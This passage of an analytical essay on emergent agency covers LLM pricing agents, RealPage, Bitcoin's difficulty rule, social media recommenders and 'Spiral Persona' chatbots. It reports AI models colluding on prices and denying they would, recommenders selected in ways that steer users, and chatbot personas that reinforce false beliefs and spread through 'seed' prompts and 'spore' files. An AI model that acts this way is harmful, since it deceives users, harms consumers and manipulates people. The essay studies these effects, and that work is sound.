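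Newer models still keep prices high. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, using the instructions that had produced the highest prices. Each firm earned an average of 27.19 per period, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. That gives a profit-gain index of about 43%, whereas GPT-4 had earned near-monopoly profits with the same instructions. The researchers also report the tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models. They cite a 2026 test by the company Andon Labs in which models that had other ways to communicate used them to collude.

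When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it answered that it would not, so asking the model is no safeguard. Telling the models to value early profits more than later ones did not lower prices, although it should make a rational seller more willing to undercut. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) examines how to reduce such behaviour.

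### Sellers, vendors and shared data

Sellers put selection pressure on pricing software by choosing which versions to keep. When Fish and colleagues tested a model with the first instructions against one with the second, the model told about undercutting charged less and earned more. A seller who tried both versions would therefore have reason to switch to the more aggressive one, and if rivals did the same, prices would fall. A vendor that supplies every seller in a market instead has reason to favour the wording that keeps prices high, because its customers earn the most as a group if they all use it. Collusion may therefore be more stable when sellers share a supplier than when each chooses alone.

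A shared supplier can also pool its customers' data. RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products based their recommendations on private records from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. Landlords signed leases at rents based on these recommendations, and those leases became data for later recommendations. Landlords did not have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025), so the feedback loop depended on thousands of decisions by their staff.

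The Justice Department alleged that RealPage had designed the software to align competitors' prices, with "guardrails" that overrode the ordinary model in ways that tended to raise rents. It also alleged that rival landlords had discussed pricing strategies at meetings for users of the software. If the allegations are right, the case involves an existing company that gained influence over a market, partly by design, rather than a new agent.

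### A law that looks for agreements

This difference matters because US competition law mainly targets agreements. RealPage had contracts with landlords, and the government argued that these amounted to unlawful agreements to share sensitive information and align prices. When two programs learn separately from public prices, there are no such contracts. Calvano and colleagues point out that programs are easier to investigate than human sellers in one respect, because an agency can obtain them and test them in a simulated version of the market, for instance by forcing a price cut.

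The federal case ended in a settlement that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025. RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to calculate a rent, with narrow exceptions. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that earlier federal guidance, withdrawn in 2023, had treated data more than three months old as unlikely to cause concern. RealPage must also let landlords reject its recommendations and must apply any limits on price changes equally to increases and decreases. These terms break the feedback loop at the point where competitors' current data entered it. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that a federal judge approved the settlement in 2026 and that RealPage did not admit wrongdoing.

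Renters had brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A Tennessee court approved settlements on 15 October 2026, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists the fund as $359,925,000 and states that the settling companies deny all the allegations. The settlements did not decide whether the landlords' use of the software had broken the law.

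Some state cases continue. In July 2026 a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. could seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords, but not compensation for residents already covered by the private settlements (Koenig, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, 2026). Other states are arguing in North Carolina that the federal settlement does not resolve their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*).

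Connecticut banned rent-setting software in 2025, and legislators in 22 states introduced more than 40 related bills that year, according to CRE Daily's *Greystar Settlement Ends Use of RealPage Rent Software*. But rules against pooling private data would not cover programs that learn to collude using only public prices.

### Two agents in a loop

Each Q-learning program is an agent in a modest sense, because it acts to increase its profit and changes its prices when their effects change. Whether the two programs together form another agent is a separate question, but the pair does have a control loop. In 92% of sessions, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any pair of prices on the list.

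Replacing one of the programs breaks the coordination, as the experiment with new partners showed, but the new pairs soon rebuilt most of it. Each arrangement is specific to the two programs that learned it, but other pairs tend to reach one of their own. This comes close to what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process.

The evidence that the pair adapts as a unit is weak. If the pair aimed at high prices, it should look for other ways to keep them high when punishment becomes impossible. Programs without memory cannot punish, and they priced almost competitively, though they had few other means available. Markets where the firms have unequal costs are a fairer test. Two firms maximising their joint profit would shift sales to the lower-cost producer. The programs instead settled on prices that gave the less efficient firm a disproportionate share of the gain and somewhat reduced the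 total.

If we treat the two pricing programs as a single agent, a cartel, we can predict the high prices and their recovery after a price cut. We can also predict both by treating the programs as two separate profit-seekers that respond to each other. This second view also explains why collusion disappears when the programs have no memory, and why they do not maximise their joint profit. The simulations therefore show a robust process that two agents sustain, but give no good reason to count the pair as a third agent.

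## Bitcoin: a network that keeps running when its operators leave

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bank or company in charge. Thousands of computers each hold a copy of the same ledger of payments, and people called miners compete to add a new block of payments to it about every ten minutes. In 2021 the Chinese government banned mining, which was close to an experiment of the kind researchers run on pricing programs but can't run on a worldwide network.

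### Why mining attracts machines

To add a block, a miner combines recent payments with an arbitrary number and feeds the result into a hash function, a formula whose output nobody can predict without doing the calculation. If the output falls below a target, the block is valid. Otherwise the miner changes the arbitrary number and tries again. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025) compares this to a lottery in which computing power produces the tickets. Finding a valid block takes an enormous number of guesses, but any computer can check one almost at once.

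The winner receives new coins, 3.125 per block since April 2024, plus fees from the people making the payments. The Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026) gives a price of about $71,000 per coin for early March 2026, which makes the new coins worth roughly $222,000 per block. The computers that hold the ledger reject any block that breaks the rules, so a miner who claimed 100 coins would receive nothing for the electricity used.

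The reward does not grow when miners add computing power. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) therefore describes mining as a zero-sum game, in which each new machine takes its share from the others. People still add machines as long as the coins sell for more than the electricity and hardware cost. When the price of Bitcoin rises, more machines become profitable, and people add them until another would only break even. Miners first used personal computers, then graphics cards and, from 2013, chips built only for mining.

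### The difficulty rule

Without a correction, more machines would mean faster blocks. Every 2,016 blocks, the network therefore resets the difficulty, a score proportional to the average number of guesses a block requires. At ten minutes each, 2,016 blocks take exactly 14 days, so the rule is:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

Suppose 1,000 identical machines are mining, and half of them leave just after a reset. The remaining machines make half as many guesses per second, so blocks take 20 minutes and the period lasts 28 days instead of 14. The difficulty then halves, and blocks take ten minutes again. If newcomers later replace the 500 missing machines, blocks speed up until the next reset doubles the difficulty. Leaving out fees, the miners earn:

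| Stage | Machines | Time per block | Coins per day, all machines | Coins per day, each machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone leaves | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 450 | 0.45 |
| Half have left, before the reset | 500 | 20 minutes | 225 | 0.45 |
| After the reset | 500 | 10 minutes | 450 | 0.90 |
| Replacements arrive, before the next reset | 1,000 | 5 minutes | 900 | 0.90 |
| After the next reset | 1,000 | 10 minutes | 450 | 0.45 |

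The miners who stay gain nothing at first, because they win a larger share of fewer blocks. After the reset, each machine earns twice as many coins as before. Anyone with an idle machine has a reason to connect it, and machines that were too inefficient to run may become profitable. This incentive depends on the price of a coin, however. If half the miners left because the price had halved, the reset would only restore each machine's original income in dollars.

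The rule also works slowly when losses are very large. A single reset can lower the difficulty by at most 75%, according to Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Experiences 28% Drop, Largest Ever As Miners Exit* (2021). If 90% of the machines left just after a reset, each block would take 100 minutes and the next reset would come 140 days later. That reset would cut the time per block only to 25 minutes, and block times would take another 35 days to return to normal.

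### China's mining ban

In September 2019 about three quarters of the world's Bitcoin mining was in China. That share had fallen to about 44% by April 2021, according to Cambridge data in *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025). The Chinese government announced its ban the next month. *Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the network's total computing power fell by 38% in June. The drop was roughly equal to China's share before the crackdown, which suggests that Chinese miners all stopped at about the same time.

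Before the reset on 3 July, blocks were taking an average of 13.9 minutes, according to the calculation in The Block's *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*. Ten divided by 13.9 is 0.72, so the formula predicts a 28% drop in difficulty. The difficulty fell by that much, from 19.93 trillion to 14.36 trillion, the largest cut in Bitcoin's history up to then. Another cut two weeks later left it 45% below its May high, according to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021).

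Miners outside China could now earn more, but the owners of the displaced machines had to find somewhere to run them. Hashrate Index estimated that they were looking for sites with about 2.2 gigawatts of power. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022), computing power fell to a low of 57 exahashes per second (EH/s), or 57 billion billion guesses per second, on 27 June. It had almost fully recovered by 21 December, at 194 EH/s, and reached a record 248 EH/s in February 2022.

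Much of the mining moved to the United States, whose share rose from 17% at the end of April 2021 to 35% at the end of August. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8% to 18%, and Russia's from 7% to 11%. These shares rose partly because total computing power fell, but US computing power also grew, from 26 EH/s in June to 71 EH/s the following January. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China.

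The figures for individual countries are less reliable than the total. They come from mining pools (groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the rewards), and miners can disguise their location. China's reported share was zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that miners could have built so much hidden capacity in a month, and thinks it more likely that many had secretly kept mining using foreign internet addresses.

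The ban therefore removed fewer people than it first seemed to, and many of the machines that appeared to be replacements were the same ones, moved to another country. Even so, the network lost more than a third of its computing power within weeks and kept adding blocks, though more slowly. Bitcoin had also already kept running after its pseudonymous founder, Satoshi Nakamoto, left. Nakamoto's last forum post was in December 2010, and the last known email was in April 2011.

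### The network in 2026

By February 2026 the network was making about 1,000 billion billion guesses per second (1,000 EH/s), according to *Bitcoin mining difficulty* (Cook, 2026). That is about four times the record of early 2022. Its electricity use is harder to establish because nobody can meter all the machines. *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix* (The Energy Mag, 2026) reports preliminary Cambridge figures of about 190 terawatt-hours a year in December 2025, up from 138 in June 2024. These figures rely largely on a survey of companies with just over half of the network's computing power. Cambridge also publishes a daily index, which estimates electricity use from the hardware that miners could run at a profit. The investment firm 21shares cites that index in *Myth* for a lower figure of about 151 terawatt-hours.

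In November 2026 miners began switching off machines, though no ban forced them to. Bitcoin's price had fallen by about 24% in a month, to roughly $58,000, while one estimate from earlier in the year put the average cash cost of mining a coin at $75,500. On 14 November the network cut the mining difficulty by 9%. By late November its computing power was 8% lower than a year before, the first annual fall since the Chinese ban, according to *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026), a German market report. Miners also have a new use for their electricity. CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Mining Enters a New Reality* reports that the mining company Core Scientific plans to leave Bitcoin by the end of the year and rent its sites for AI computing.

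The two episodes help distinguish two feedback loops. The difficulty rule keeps the time between blocks steady, as it did in both years, but computing power depends on a second loop, in which profits attract machines and losses drive them away. In 2021 mining still paid well outside China, so the machines came back. When bitcoin's price falls far enough, the same loop shrinks the network.

### Merkle's living thing and the thermostat

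Five years before the ban, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle described Bitcoin as "the first example of a new form of life" in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance* (2016). He was explaining to non-technical readers why people were excited about decentralised autonomous organisations, which follow rules in shared software instead of instructions from managers. In his account, Bitcoin lives because people pay for its service, and it can in turn pay people to keep it alive. If one copy of the ledger is corrupted, the others carry on without it. He saw only one realistic way to kill it, which was to make its service so useless that nobody would pay for it, and it would then "starve to death".

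This argument is strongest on payments. A firm needs somebody to recruit new staff, whereas Bitcoin offers the same terms to anyone with a suitable machine, and the offer improves automatically when others leave. The events of 2021 fit this account well. But Bitcoin's participants can change its rules if enough of them agree, so Merkle went too far in writing that it can't be changed. Participants in Ethereum, then the second-largest cryptocurrency network, changed their rules in September 2022, when they replaced mining with a system that relies on people putting their own coins at risk. Ethereum's own forecast was that this would cut its energy use by 99.5%.

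One objection to Merkle is that a thermostat also corrects itself, and nobody thinks it is alive. *Bitcoin difficulty adjustment*, a page by the mining company Simple Mining, calls the rule "a thermostat for block time". Merkle could answer that Bitcoin, unlike a thermostat, pays for its own electricity and attracts replacements for its broken parts. This makes Bitcoin much better than a thermostat at sustaining itself, but no better at changing its methods.

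Suppose governments imposed a tax on miners that rose so steeply whenever the difficulty fell that each cut drove away more computing power than it made up for. Blocks would slow down, the rule would cut the difficulty again, and more miners would leave. Like the thermostat connected to a cooler, the rule would worsen the problem it was meant to correct.

The rule can't detect this mistake because its only input is how long the last 2,016 blocks took. A ban, a fall in price and a power cut all produce the same response if they slow the blocks equally. In the terms of Miehling and colleagues, the rule has no outcome model, because nothing in the software represents miners, prices or the reason an easier puzzle should speed up blocks. Nakamoto understood that connection and built a response to it into the code, so the network can correct itself without such a model.

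### What Nakamoto did not design

Nakamoto designed the reward and the difficulty rule, but neither specifies who should mine or how. Competition for the reward led to specialised chips, warehouses full of machines and mining pools. By the end of 2024, four pools directed more than 75% of the network's computing power. Pool operators usually choose which payments go into a block, so they could exclude some people's payments from a currency that was meant to have no gatekeepers. Miners can quickly switch to another pool, which limits this power. This concentration has made existing companies more powerful, but it has not produced a new agent.

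The industry also defends its interests, although the evidence is thinner. In January 2024 the US Energy Information Administration obtained emergency clearance to survey miners' electricity use. After legal proceedings, it withdrew the survey on 1 March as part of its negotiations with mining companies. The Congressional Research Service reports that by April 2026 the agency had not tried again to collect data on the industry. Like lobbying, a legal challenge can protect an industry from a government's plans. The companies had their own reasons to avoid the survey, so we need not suppose that the network was protecting itself through them.

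Bitcoin's protocol, the set of rules that all participants follow, is hard to change, partly by design. Other computers reject blocks that break the current rules, so a miner who adopts new rules alone earns nothing. The miners' investments are another obstacle, which nobody planned. When Ethereum abandoned mining, its miners could no longer use their equipment there. Some shut down, and others moved to different currencies. Bitcoin miners would have even more reason to oppose such a change because their chips have few other uses, though Ethereum's switch suggests that miners' interests do not always prevail.

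### Persistence without adaptation

Bitcoin easily passes the first two of the four tests for emergent agency. Its code contains a control loop that anyone can read, and the network has survived the departure of its founder and the sudden loss of much of its computing power. This makes it a clear example of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to run its course whoever carries out the steps.

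The network does much worse on adaptation. When China changed the consequences of mining there, miners moved to Kazakhstan or hid their locations, but they did so to protect their own income. If the network as a whole aimed to keep its miners, we would expect it to offer them more when mining stopped paying. Instead, the rule divides the same number of coins among fewer machines, and about every four years the protocol halves the reward for each block, even if miners are already losing money.

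The larger group of Bitcoin's developers, miners and users might adapt by agreeing on a better rule, but its members would do so by discussing the problem and deciding what to do, much as a committee does. Treating the network as an agent also does not improve predictions. The assumption that miners seek profit explains both why they returned after 2021 and why some are leaving in 2026, while the assumption that the network tries to survive explains only their return.

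A system can therefore persist without adapting. A fixed rule and a steady supply of payments have kept Bitcoin running for more than fifteen years after its designer left, but the rule itself provides no alternative method if the present one stops working.

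## Social media ranking: users, publishers and companies shaping one another

The programs that choose what people see on social media keep changing, unlike Bitcoin's difficulty rule, which stays the same whatever miners do. Companies retrain these programs on users' behaviour, which depends partly on what the programs showed earlier. Publishers and political parties adapt by posting what the ranking favours. Much of the evidence about how these reactions combine comes from a single change Facebook made in 2018.

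### From an engagement target to new training data

Users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day and read only a few hundred each, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. A recommender system, software that selects and orders content for each user, decides which few hundred. The loop has five steps:

1. The company sets a target. It earns money from advertising, so it wants people to keep using the platform, but that aim is too general to decide which post to show next. It therefore picks something it can count, such as comments or viewing time.
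2. A model predicts how each user would respond to each available post, and ranks the posts accordingly.
3. Users read, comment, share or leave.
4. Publishers and parties see which of their posts did well and make more like them.
5. The responses to this new mix of posts become training data for the next version of the model.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

During 2017 Facebook's users commented, liked and reshared less and less. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. In January 2018 the company began to rank posts by "meaningful social interactions", a score meant to favour exchanges between friends and family over passive viewing. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook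 but get more out of it.

An internal note gives the points for each response, as reported by Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*:

| Response | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Hagey and Horwitz list an RSVP at 30 points and a reply to an invitation separately at 5, but their other figures match. Facebook then multiplied the total by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It set the weights in little more than a month, with the help of a survey of over 69,000 people in five countries. According to Nieman Lab (2021), an emoji scored more than a like because it took an extra step, which Facebook saw as a sign of stronger feeling.

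A comment could count as significant if it had about five different words, whatever those words were. Suppose a holiday photo gets 200 likes and two significant comments from close friends, while a provocative post gets 20 likes and 40 significant comments from angry users. Without any multiplier, the photo scores 260 and the provocative post scores 1,220. If all the responses to the provocative post come from strangers, its score falls to 366, which is still higher than the photo's.

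In the autumn of 2018 Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were spreading while its videos and articles about animals struggled. His staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from political parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change to Facebook's ranking. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning.

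These accounts come from people with a stake in the matter. BuzzFeed had lost traffic, and a political party may prefer to blame its attacks on Facebook. Facebook's own data gave the accounts some support. An internal analysis in November 2018 found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern held well beyond BuzzFeed. But a Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that researchers found Republican groups' posts did better in the United States after the change, but said they could not establish the cause without seeing the algorithm.

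The company kept revising the formula. In spring 2020 it gave less weight to the reshares and comments it predicted further down a chain of sharing, but only for civic and health posts. When staff proposed going further, Zuckerberg said he would not if it meant losing much engagement, according to a memo by the team's leader. That autumn Facebook planned to cut the value of the "angry" emoji, by then 1.5 points, to zero.

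### When a model changes the data it learns from

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models this kind of loop mathematically. A prediction is performative if it influences the outcome it is about. A survey of the same name (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. When a site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A forecast of light traffic can attract enough drivers to make traffic heavy.

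Let θ stand for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data people generate once the company deploys it. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average loss, or penalty for error, on data D. Each round of retraining then follows this rule:

new θ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(old θ))

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it produced gives back the same model. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss of any model when each is measured on the data it would itself produce. A company can check stability with data it already has, but to check optimality it would have to know how people would behave under models it has never deployed.

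A small example shows how the two can come apart. Suppose a feed contains calm posts and angry posts, and a fraction x of it is angry. Angry posts earn 9 − 4x points per view, because users tire of them. Calm posts earn 8 − 8x, because publishers put less work into them as anger spreads. After each round, the model takes the average points for each kind of post as its new predictions, and the company divides the next feed in proportion:

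next angry share = angry points ÷ (angry points + calm points)

| Round | Angry share of feed | Points per angry post | Points per calm post | Average points per view | Next angry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 57% |
| 2 | 57% | 6.7 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 66% |
| 3 | 66% | 6.4 | 2.7 | 5.1 | 70% |
| Stable point | 75% | 6.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 75% |

At 75% the model's predictions are exactly right, so retraining changes nothing. But an entirely calm feed would earn 8 points per view instead of 5. The company cannot discover this by comparing the two kinds of post, because angry posts earn more than calm ones in every round.

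A company can keep fitting its model to the latest data and still do worse on its own target. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) proved that a stable model, one that retraining leaves unchanged, can be the worst possible by the measure that training minimises. In one version of their example, the model is a number θ between −1 and 1, deploying it produces the data z = 0.75θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. The loss after deployment is therefore −0.25θ², which is lowest at θ = 1 or −1 and highest at 0. But for any given data, the best choice is θ = z, so a company that started at 1 would retrain to 0.75, then 0.56, then 0.42, and approach 0.

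Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if:

ε < γ ÷ β

ε measures how strongly the data shift when the model changes, γ how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β how much the slope of the loss changes when the data change. After each round, at most εβ/γ of the distance to the stable point remains. In the example from Miller and colleagues, γ and β are 1 and ε is 0.75, so three quarters of the distance remains each time. When the data shift only slightly, stable and optimal models tend to be close together.

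Real feeds may not settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the guarantee disappears if any of its conditions fails. One condition is a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally lack. The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company deploys it. If so, a company could easily undo the harm by restoring the old ranking, but a party that has replaced its policy writers with attack specialists may not change back when the ranking does.

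### Learners that gain by changing their users

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a model to reduce its loss. It can learn, by fitting people's present behaviour better, or steer, by changing their behaviour in ways that lower the loss. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) used an early simulation to study whether ordinary training leads to steering.

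In the simulation, a recommender predicted which articles users would click and chose one for the top position. Seeing an article on a topic always made users more interested in that topic, and users came back more often if the top article suited them. The recommender could therefore become more accurate by learning what its users liked, or by ending up with users who were easier to predict.

The researchers compared ordinary training with a version that added an outer loop. In the outer loop, 20 models trained side by side, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replaced the least accurate fifth. This selection produced accurate models sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users more quickly. The extra change appeared only among models with more than 60% accuracy. Ordinary training adjusts a model to reduce its current errors,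 so it doesn't reward making future users more predictable. Selection between models can reward this, even though the measure of success is the same.

The simulation cannot show how easily real people change, because the researchers built the users' susceptibility into it. But real companies also select among models, so the same effect is worth looking for there. Facebook, for instance, tried several strengths of its 2018 formula on subsets of users before the launch, according to Metz. If a company keeps whichever version scores best over weeks, it could favour one that steers its users without anybody intending this. Krueger and colleagues point out that the incentive can arise wherever human feedback trains a system, which would include chatbots trained on user approval.

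As a remedy, they also tried moving the models between separate copies of the simulated world so that none could benefit from changes it had made. This worked in two very simple test problems but not in the recommender.

### Experiments on real feeds

The largest experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In three of them, researchers changed consenting users' feeds for three months. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, reports that this changed what people saw and how much they used the platforms, but had no notable effect on their political attitudes. The project's leaders, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, said they did not know why, but in the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, they suggest that three months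 may have been too short, or that the platforms had already been around too long.

Later studies looked more closely at what ranking selects. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) studied 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, published in a journal in 2025. In February 2023, they collected the first ten posts in each user's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts that user followed. The users then rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which set each came from.

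The ranked posts expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings vary), and more hostility to the other political side, by 0.24. They also made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17. Users liked the ranked posts slightly better overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Engagement is thus a poor guide to what people say they want from political posts, though not a bad one for the whole feed.

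When Milli and colleagues reordered the posts shown to each user by what that person said they wanted, the feed contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because posts from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side dropped out. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The reordered feed and the engagement feed did not differ significantly in their effect on how readers felt about either side. There may have been few civil posts from opponents to promote, because the ranking had only about 20 posts per person to choose from.

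In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed how much hostile political content people saw, whereas earlier experiments had changed the order of posts or the mix of sources. In the summer of 2024, they recruited 1,256 X users, who installed a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democratic norms, and classed a post with at least four as hostile. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down some users' feeds and added hostile posts to others', while control groups kept their usual feeds.

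| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards, 0–100 scale | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0–100 scale | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the shift in warmth to about three years of change in American attitudes. The shift is still small on a 100-point scale, and both intervals come close to zero. The effects on anger did not appear in the survey after the experiment.

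The experiment also complicates the usual account of the loop. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile ones drew no more than moderate political ones, and moving them in the feed had no significant effect on how much people used X. This suggests that a company could show fewer hostile posts without people using its platform much less. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, from 2026, proposes a more specific mechanism. Some users, especially Democrats, reply to posts that clash with their values, the ranking treats the replies as signs of interest, and they see more such posts. According to the paper, this mechanism still needs a causal test.

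None of these experiments measures how publishers respond to ranking. A newspaper writes for the whole platform, so it has no reason to change its articles because a small sample of users sees a different feed. Milli and colleagues make this point about the 2020 studies and about their own, which covered a single moment. People had written the posts in their newest-first feed for a platform that already ranked by engagement, so the comparison may understate the long-run effect of engagement ranking. The evidence that publishers and parties change what they produce still comes mainly from Facebook's internal documents.

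### Recommenders as adversaries

Some philosophers think the recommender deserves more attention as an agent. Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* defines a system as adversarial to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising a measure that depends on the person acting against their higher-order goals, meaning goals people choose on reflection, such as health or a career. The system does not have to represent those goals or intend harm.

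Crook argues that people are good at noticing agents that have bodies and move by themselves. A recommender has no body, so people fail to recognise it as an agent, even though it pursues its target flexibly and learns from experience. As a result, they don't take the precautions they would take with a pushy salesman. Crook applies this argument to compulsive use of video and social media sites, and sets four conditions for it to hold. People must suffer harm by acting against their higher-order goals, the system must be adversarial, its agent-like abilities must contribute to the harm, and people's failure to recognise it as an agent must also contribute. He considers the last condition the most contentious. The evidence for it is that people respond differently to software depending on how others describe it, and he calls this evidence merely suggestive.

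The condition about being adversarial is also open to doubt. An hour that someone enjoyed and an hour they regret add equally to viewing time, so a model that maximises viewing time works against users only where this conflicts with what they want. The ratings that Milli and colleagues collected suggest such a conflict for political posts, but not for the feed as a whole.

The recommender's goal comes from the company. The model promotes absorbing videos because the company rewards viewing time, and it would promote something else if the company changed the target. A sceptic can say that the target therefore explains everything Crook wants to explain, but this does not rule out that the recommender is an agent. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, a system counts as an agent, at least together with its training, if it is retrained when its recommendations begin to have different effects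 and then recommends differently. Crook's account helps predict which methods the model will find, since engineers specify only the target, but the company matters more for deciding who should change that target.

### The loop as a candidate agent

The system of users, publishers, parties, model and company has both kinds of feedback. Rewarding provocative posts encourages more of them, which is a strengthening loop. The company adds a control loop by tracking engagement and changing the formula when engagement falls, as it did in 2018.

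Most participants are replaceable. The news site Topix lost 53% of its traffic in the first half of 2018 and its owners sold it the next year, while other publishers went on competing for attention. Political parties in several countries described similar pressure, which suggests that it did not depend on particular politicians. Facebook is not replaceable in this way, because it can change what it rewards whenever it likes. Bitcoin, by contrast, has no operator who can reduce the reward for mining.

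Facebook has used this control, and the results are evidence against the idea that a new agent has formed. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) compared news outlets with pages that the changes should not have affected, such as those of shops and sports leagues, and found that news became less visible. If the loop as a whole aimed to spread provocative news, we would expect its participants to have found another way to keep that news visible. The clearest resistance to reform came in 2020 from Zuckerberg, who was protecting the company's own target.

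Treating the loop as an agent doesn't help much with prediction either. The documents describe roughly the behaviour we would expect from a company that wants engagement, publishers that want readers and parties that want votes. Facebook's researchers reported that Spanish parties tried not to attack their opponents, but that ultimately "you use what works".

This is better described as an existing agent gaining power. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use the term "performative power" for a platform's ability to steer people through its predictions. In 2018 Facebook wanted more comments, but political parties in Poland and Spain said it also changed how they campaigned. Nothing in the documents suggests that Facebook set out to do this.

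## Chatbot personas that users spread, and the campaign to keep GPT-4o

Social media companies rank what people have written, but a chatbot writes text itself, and its users can pass that text on to other people and chatbots. In 2025 this produced a pattern that some observers took for a new kind of agent. Adele Lopez described the pattern that September in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), after searching by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts on Reddit and a few other sites.

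A persona is the character a chatbot keeps up during a conversation, with a name, a manner and apparent concerns. Around the beginning of April 2025, ChatGPT users began to report that their chatbot had "awakened". Most seem to have been using GPT-4o, OpenAI's default model for ChatGPT at the time. The personas, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, had a lot in common. They claimed to be self-aware, dwelt on spirals and recursion, expressed distress that a persona ended with its chat, and often used alchemical symbols.

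In the typical case that Lopez pieced together, the user introduced the persona on Reddit in May, along with a long manifesto that the chatbot had written. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* quotes a post that ends by saying that the persona, Nexis, wrote it, not the user. By June many of these users and their personas had a project. Some posted "seeds", short prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats. Some made "spores", files that describe one persona in enough detail to restore it in a new chat or in another company's model. Others founded forums or campaigned for AI rights. By July chatbots were writing almost everything that some accounts posted.

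Few of these users became psychotic, but Lopez judged most cases harmful, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. The effects she found ranged from preventing suicide to causing it.

### How far the evidence goes

Lopez could find only people who posted, so her search can't show how common these personas were. She cites a figure of 190 million people using ChatGPT each day. If one in 100,000 of them had developed such a persona, there would have been 1,900 cases, enough to produce results like hers even though the pattern was very rare. She also names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors. She had no comparison group of other Reddit users, so we can't tell how much more common these were among the people she found.

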